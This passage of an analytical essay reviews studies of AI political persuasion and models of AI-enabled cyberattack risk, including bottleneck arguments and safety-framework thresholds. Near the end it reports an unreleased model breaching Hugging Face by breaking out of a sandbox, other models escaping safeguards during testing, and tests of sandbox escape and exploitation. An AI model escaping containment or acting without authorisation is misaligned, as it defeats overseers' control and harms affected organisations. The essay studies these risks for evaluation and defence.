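The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the assumptions about how much of each method's effect survives. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the ads would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any version of the chatbot. Even if the $100 figure is right, the chatbot loses its advantage once its real effect falls to between half and three quarters of the experimental one, depending on how the campaign recruits people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently, and there is some reason to, since a person who chooses to open a chat is presumably paying attention. But they also found that people from the survey panel engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. They also describe the persuaded people as votes, although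 someone who changes their mind about tuition fees may still vote the same way.

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, for the version that later appeared in a journal.

The cost figures are more useful for showing where the money goes. About 5 cents of the $3.68 pays for running the model, and the rest pays for advertising. A free model would save a campaign only about a dollar per persuaded person.

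Chen and colleagues also concluded that chatbots are much harder to scale. The survey panel has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered payment, and 73 of them (0.9%) typed at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at that rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 people. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million viewers and gain about 21,000.

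Those totals don't obviously favour YouTube. For every 10,000 people who see the video or the invitation to chat, the video persuades 5 and the invitation about 4. This near-tie again depends on the 1% assumption, and at 14% the video would persuade 70. So the evidence that it's harder to reach people with chatbots is good if ads work about as well as the median expert thinks, but rather weak if they work as badly as assumed in the $100 figure.

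### Newer models against better persuaders

Acceptance has improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 19,145 people in total. On the same immigration question, four models from 2025 raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the effect faded at the same rate as in the earlier study, about 7.8 points would remain after five weeks, and the chatbot's cost would fall to between $31 and $47 per persuaded person. Both figures are guesses, because the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

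A chatbot that is more persuasive than a short video might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with 6,923 people who had text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the experiments on policy opinions, the researchers measured how far participants' agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with participants who had chatted about something non-political.

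| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

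Much of the AI's advantage comes from its speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. They suggest that making more claims may raise the chance that a person hears the one argument that appeals to them. If so, the model can persuade someone without predicting which argument will work, because it can try dozens in a single conversation.

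A 13-point change on an agreement scale doesn't mean the AI persuaded 13% of people, so these results can't go directly into the cost formula. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

Some opinions may be harder to change. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points towards Harris. People probably hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about most of the policies in these studies.

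### How long the change lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original change in opinion. Chen and colleagues found a similar result after five weeks, when about 5 of the original 13 points remained.

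Much less of the effect remains over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the contest with human persuaders for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

If the chatbot's effect in the 2025 cost study faded as much, about 1.8 of its original 13 points would remain, and each person who stayed persuaded would cost between about $130 and $200. The date of the follow-up can therefore change the estimated cost more than the choice of model does. The effect of ads would presumably fade too, so the higher cost doesn't make ads the better choice. Fading may not matter to a campaign that talks to voters the day before an election, but one that wants to change a country's attitude to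 immigration would have to keep talking to people.

### Changed minds and changed behaviour

An execution test that measures only opinions can miss what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions under their own names. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

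The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that gained the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but had the smallest effect on signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about opinions may generalise poorly to behaviour.

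That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in the signatures they gained (16 to 24 points), so chance could easily have changed their order. The result for the factual strategy is somewhat more convincing because the first experiment had a similar result. In that experiment, telling models to give facts about the issue nearly tripled the effect on support for the petition but gained no extra signatures.

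Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A good audience for one purpose may be a poor one for the other, so even a perfect discovery score would have to be reported with the persuader's goal.

In the contest with human persuaders, the AI also increased donations to Save the Children. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI added 21 pence to the average gift, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

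### Does picking the right argument help?

Tailoring arguments to the individual made models only slightly more persuasive in the study of 707 issues, although many people worry that models will work out what each voter wants to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person, in some cases including age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points to the effect, while the average conversation moved people by about 9 points.

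Choosing among arguments helped somewhat more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. Another model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the trained model chose one. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively.

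Judgements without such training are a poor guide. Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that how persuasive people find a message rarely correlates with how much it changes opinions. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a "medium" persuasion risk. The finding is close to a direct answer on whether success at discovering arguments predicts success at changing opinions, since a message that raters find persuasive can still change few minds.

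Advice about which arguments to use may not carry over between models either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large study, telling models to use information in their arguments made them more persuasive. When Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction in their first experiment, it made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### When the target is another model

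Human experiments need thousands of paid participants, so some evaluators have one model try to persuade another. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) assessed 18 models and counted a significant shift in either human or model opinions as successful persuasion. It placed most in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None reached the red zone, where development or release should stop. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for persuasion.

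The overall rating doesn't separate human targets from model targets, which can differ a great deal. A model that plays the target always receives the message, whereas a person might get bored or close the window, so the test doesn't measure reception. Acceptance may differ as well. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, so a chatbot that reports a new opinion may only be agreeing with its partner. Unless the evaluators give the chatbot a memory, the test also can't show whether the change would last a month.

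Hackenburg and colleagues' reply-choosing model made conversations more persuasive to humans, especially for open models, which suggests that a model can stand in for people to some extent. But it had learned from tens of thousands of real changes of opinion, and a chatbot playing a voter has had no such training. A test between models might still rank persuaders in roughly the right order. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same persuaders against both kinds of target and compare the rankings. Without that check, a shift in a model's stated opinion is weak evidence of how many people would change theirs, and it gives no information about the cost of reaching them.

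### Reach when a billion people use chatbots

In the cost formula, halving the cost of reaching someone helps exactly as much as doubling the share who are persuaded. Tappin treats reach as the bottleneck because it varies far more than persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The experiments fit this, since the AI models shifted people's opinions less than three times as far as random members of the public did.

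Hackenburg and colleagues also warn in all three studies that their conditions would be hard to reproduce. Their participants were paid, and in the contest with human persuaders the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long unpaid.

The obvious reply is that people already talk to chatbots. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and some of their conversations concern politics. Nobody has to buy an advertisement to start them. If the only expense is the 5 cents for running the model, and 5% of people stay persuaded after five weeks, the cost falls to

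$0.05 ÷ 0.05 = $1

per persuaded person, compared with $48 to $74 for a campaign that has to recruit its audience.

The company that runs a chatbot controls access to its users. A political party or a foreign government can't make ChatGPT argue its case to them, so it still has to find its own audience unless it gains control of the system. Chen, Kalla and Le consider such a takeover a serious risk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could also tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Reaching an audience can therefore be the bottleneck for nearly everyone except developers, for whom it is hardly a problem.

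Even a developer would reach fewer people than its number of users suggests, because users choose the subject and most don't come for politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news however widely they use AI, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Suppose 1% of a billion users each have a single persuasive conversation. At a rate of 5%, about 500,000 of those 10 million people would still be persuaded five weeks later. The month of YouTube ads would persuade about 294,000 if the median expert's estimate is right. On these assumptions, a chatbot with a billion users would persuade about 1.7 times as many people as one large advertising campaign.

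The chatbot could also repeat the conversation the following week, which might keep the effect from fading. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which may matter more than reaching more people if the persuader already has an audience.

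## Which stage limits real-world harm

A chatbot that nobody opens persuades nobody, however good its arguments are. By the same reasoning, a model that finds software flaws but can't exploit them is fairly harmless. Written out in full, this bottleneck argument has three steps:

1. An attack causes harm only if every stage succeeds.
2. So the whole attack can't succeed more often than its weakest stage does.
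3. So help with any other stage adds little to the risk.

A company that accepts the argument that execution limits real-world harm can release a model without much worry if it scores high on discovery but low on execution.

### Testing the argument

Step 1 is true of any particular route to harm, but attackers usually have several routes. Someone who buys a stolen password can log in to a company's network without finding a software flaw. Different people or models can also complete different stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals called initial access brokers, who steal login details and sell them to others. The buyers may then use them for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so a broker can contribute to a ransomware attack without being able to carry one out.

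If an attacker can exploit only 10% of the flaws they find, even finding every flaw won't raise their success rate above 10%.

Step 3 doesn't follow, because that limit may be far above the attacker's current success rate. Suppose the attacker finds a flaw 20% of the time and exploits 10% of the flaws they find. Execution is the weaker stage, and the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. A model that made discovery perfect would raise this fivefold, to 10%, without any help on execution. Help with discovery adds little only if discovery already works most of the time, as it did for the burglar who spotted most of the unlocked doors. The laboratory trial was similar, since more than half of the novices could grow cells without a model.

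The argument also concerns a single attempt, and software makes attempts cheap. If an attack on one company succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 similar companies has a good chance of breaking into at least one:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, attacking 300 companies gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. This kind of repetition helps a thief who will take anybody's money more than a spy who wants one ministry's files. It doesn't help if the model can't do the weakest stage at all, and it helps much less in biology, where each attempt uses up materials and time.

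Finally, the stage that limits harm can change. If new models raise discovery from 20% to 80% for the attacker in the earlier example, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 2% to 8%. If a later model then raises execution from 10% to 90%, the success rate jumps to 72%. It would have reached only 18% if discovery had stayed at 20%. So an improvement that seems unimportant at first can increase the damage the next one does. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 fully exploited none of the flaws in the standard setup in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra exploited all of them by September, so a company may not have long to prepare.

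### One model, two users

The bottleneck also depends on who is using the model. Consider two hypothetical users, a novice who is bad at both stages and an expert who writes excellent exploits but has trouble finding flaws. Models A and B both find flaws 80% of the time, but A exploits 10% of the flaws it finds and B exploits 50%. In this example, the user relies at each stage on their own skill or the model's, whichever is better.

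| User | Finds a flaw | Exploits it | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Novice with model A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Novice with model B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Expert alone | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Expert with model A | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Expert with model B | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Model A multiplies the novice's success rate by 32 and the expert's by only 4, but it raises the expert's rate by 48 percentage points and the novice's by less than 8. Which of them gets more uplift depends on whether uplift means the ratio of the success rates with and without the model or the difference between them.

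Switching from model A to model B makes the novice five times as successful but does not help the expert. A company that tested the two models only with experts would conclude that better execution adds no risk. If it tested model A only with novices, it might conclude that the model is fairly safe because 92% of their attacks fail.

The number of users also matters. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each attack one target with model A, the novices succeed about 80 times and the experts about 6. The experts may still do more damage, since they can probably choose better-defended and more valuable targets.

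These numbers overstate what a novice can do, because a novice also has to recognise when the model is right and follow its instructions correctly. The novices in the laboratory trial often couldn't do this.

### Where AI could save attackers the most

In their 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a bottleneck as a stage that puts significant hurdles in the attacker's way. They look for these hurdles in the time, effort and knowledge that each stage takes. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a steep drop in what attackers need for stages that used to be demanding. Finding a zero-day flaw, for instance, can take an expert months.

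A stage can be slow but reliable. An attacker who always finds a flaw after six months of work has a discovery rate of 100%, so by the earlier definition discovery can't be the bottleneck. But if a model cuts the six months to a day, the attacker can launch far more attacks, and a success rate per attempt would not reflect that increase.

To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues began with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. From these and from records of past breaches, they chose seven typical attack chains:

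- phishing, which tricks people into giving up access or information
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a service until it stops working
- interception of other people's communications
- SQL injection, which sends commands to a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks

They then looked for bottlenecks in each chain, using breach data from the security firm Mandiant and a survey in which experts estimated the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. To test models on those stages, they selected 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. They compared the set of chains to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Evaluators could price the same basket for each new model to see which stages were getting cheaper.

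The 12,000 cases show where attackers wanted help, but not where help made a difference. The published examples include looking up known flaws, getting help with malicious scripts and writing more convincing emails. Attackers may ask most often about tasks they could do without help, only more slowly. Part of the evidence comes from the use of Gemini, Google's own model, so it may miss attackers who prefer other companies' models.

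Rodriguez and colleagues planned to measure savings directly, for example by comparing how long a task takes with and without AI. But the test results they report are success rates, so the size of any saving is a matter of judgement.

These scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model limited to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded on 40% of tests of operational security (avoiding detection and identification) but only about 6% of tests of exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

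By September 2026, Irregular's tests of isolated skills showed the opposite pattern for GPT-6 Astra, which did far better at exploitation than at evasion. The two sets of tests differ, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a company that used the 2025 scores to decide where to put safeguards in late 2026 would probably protect the wrong stage.

### From test scores to expected damage

A success rate doesn't say how much harm to expect. Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate this in dollars. They built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method, and in each they multiplied four factors:

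yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Suppose 200 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model draws in another 100 attackers and lets everyone make 10 attempts a year, the expected damage triples to $60 million, even though the success rate, which is the only factor the bottleneck argument covers, is still 2%.

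For that factor, Murray and colleagues divide each attack into the tactics in MITRE's catalogue and multiply the conditional chances of success. Nobody has measured these chances, so the researchers asked experts to estimate them. An expert looks at a task from the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark and imagines a model that can solve it but nothing harder. The expert then estimates how often an attacker with that model would succeed at a particular step. The project's method paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says that estimators should be less certain when the task and the step are dissimilar, but needn't assume a lower chance of success.

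Nine security experts made these estimates for one risk model, which concerns ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The risk models rest on several assumptions:

- The attacker must succeed at every step in the model, and the model has only one path. This makes the estimates too low if attackers can find a way around a step.
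- Each step either succeeds or fails. In practice an attacker may half succeed, for example by getting in but leaving evidence that makes a later step harder.
- The attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. This makes the estimates too high if safeguards work.
- Defenders don't respond to the new attacks. This also makes the estimates too high, at least over time.

The access assumption can matter a lot. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), concerned attacks by criminals on large corporations. It asked experts only about the step of developing and deploying malware, and it separated the chance of getting access to the model's abilities from the chance of success with access. The experts estimated only the second. Suppose attackers succeed at this step 10% of the time by themselves and 40% of the time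 with the model, and safeguards keep out nine attackers in ten. The average success rate is then

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 13%

An estimate that ignored the safeguards would give 40%.

In Murray and colleagues' models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, an attack that doesn't require finding a flaw in software. This is plausible because AI systems write personalised emails well, but neither benchmark tests that skill. The estimate therefore comes mostly from Claude's general judgement about phishing rather than from the benchmark scores.

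Across the nine scenarios in the models, AI does not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and no single factor explains most of the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would draw more police attention.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. Claude's simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI, which by itself lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

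The human and simulated experts also disagreed about ransomware against small companies, the only scenario both groups assessed. The humans expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The structure is more useful than the figures, because someone who disagrees with a forecast can say which factor they would change.

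### AI-found flaws in the real world

In the first half of 2026, a surge in newly found flaws did not lead to a surge in attacks, which suggests that finding flaws is not all that holds attackers back. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared this list with 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in that period. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

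The number of published flaws of all kinds rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". That conclusion is fair for the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show that attackers were stopped at the execution stage.

If attackers want to use only 13 of 1,000 flaws and succeed with all 13, the exploitation rate is 1.3% and their success rate is 100%. If they try to use 130 of the 1,000 and succeed with 13, the exploitation rate is still 1.3%, but their success rate is 10%. Better exploit-writing would change nothing in the first case but could lead to ten times as many successful attacks in the second.

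The real figure reflects attackers' choices as well as their abilities. They have no reason to exploit a flaw in software that hardly anyone uses, or one that doesn't lead to anything valuable. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

Defenders also affect how many flaws get exploited. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) points out that software makers find many of the flaws themselves. If they release a fix before attackers learn of a flaw, attackers can exploit that flaw only against people who haven't updated.

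Fixes can't fully explain why attackers have exploited so few of the flaws found in Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced 23,019 findings but has listed only 1,611 of them in its public ledger, and Garrity (2026) counted 27 released patches for those 1,611 by 21 July. That count may be too low, because 126 of Anthropic's findings had already been published as flaws, and published flaws usually have a fix. Attackers had exploited one of the 126. They may never have heard of most of the other findings, since Anthropic hadn't published the details.

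Timing also makes the figure hard to interpret. Glasswing began in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May. Attackers had only about six weeks to exploit a flaw published in mid-May before the end of June, and exploitation often takes longer.

Perhaps the biggest problem is that the 1,061 flaws include only those that somebody reported and credited to AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has reason to keep it secret. The 1.3% therefore mostly describes what happened to flaws that defenders and researchers found. It also doesn't show how often attackers used AI to write the 14 exploits.

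The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which suggests faster execution. This covers all 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list, whether or not AI helped find them. AI may have helped attackers write exploits sooner, but the median would also fall if attackers lost interest in flaws that are several years old. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. That number should have risen if attackers had become much faster at exploiting new flaws.

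### A breach without a malicious user

Murray and colleagues mention cases from 2025 in which AI systems meaningfully helped people carry out cyberattacks. In such cases a person supplies the goal and often carries out some of the stages. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models from other leading companies also escaped safeguards during testing.

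The breach shows that a model can complete every stage of at least one real intrusion. It doesn't show how often models succeed, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts.

Risk models that start with a number of attackers can miss harm that an AI model causes on its own. In Murray and colleagues' formula, for example, zero attackers cause zero damage. OpenAI now considers two routes to serious harm from cyberattacks: a malicious person using the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. On the second route, the model may have to complete every stage by itself, so its end-to-end ability matters more than the uplift it gives a user.

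Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's newer tests, contains 22 challenges built around the kinds of software the company uses in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1. OpenAI adds that success on a challenge doesn't mean the model could escape from its real systems, which have further layers of protection.

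### Thresholds for a stage and for a whole attack

The Frontier Model Forum lists cyber thresholds from its members' safety frameworks, and Microsoft's come closest to following the stages. At its medium level, a model helps a low-skilled person with tasks such as identifying a target and planning, "but not execution". At the high level, it helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. At the critical level, it either helps a low-skilled person both identify and exploit major flaws, or enables experts with ample resources to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

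Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "high" cyber level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws. A model that automated only discovery would meet neither condition, but it might still reach the level if discovery had been the bottleneck.

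In biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for different users. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce expertise that Anthropic considers the "primary barrier" to new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy one without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Both thresholds cover every stage from obtaining or designing a weapon to deploying it, but in the second Anthropic also identifies the stage it thinks is hardest.

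The Forum notes that most cyber frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. In the invented example, model A quadrupled the expert's success rate, while most of the novice's attacks still failed. A company with a threshold only for novices could have missed the expert's improvement.

A model can reach OpenAI's critical cyber level through zero-day exploits or through whole attacks, and both routes require more than a high score on discovery or execution alone. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical partly because of tests in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. Experts supervised these tests for safety but gave the model no ideas or directions.

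In one test, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, it found several unknown flaws in the kernel of a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher permissions, all within 12 hours.

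These tests are good evidence that Astra can complete both stages on some hardened software. The condition on zero-day exploits requires them for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many. Irregular also saw Astra succeed against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never against a fully hardened target. AISI's later results on Zero Energy support the rating under its other condition, a complete attack on a network.

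The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After warning about Astra in August, OpenAI paused any work on the model that didn't comply with its new safeguards. By 18 August, it was rewriting the framework.

The bottleneck argument is more convincing as a plan for defence, since blocking any necessary stage stops the attack. OpenAI relies on this in biology, where it worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one safeguard because it expects an attacker would need repeated help tailored to several steps. In cybersecurity, it warns that a user can spread an attack over several accounts and sessions so that each request looks acceptable on its own, so it assesses the risk of the whole operation.
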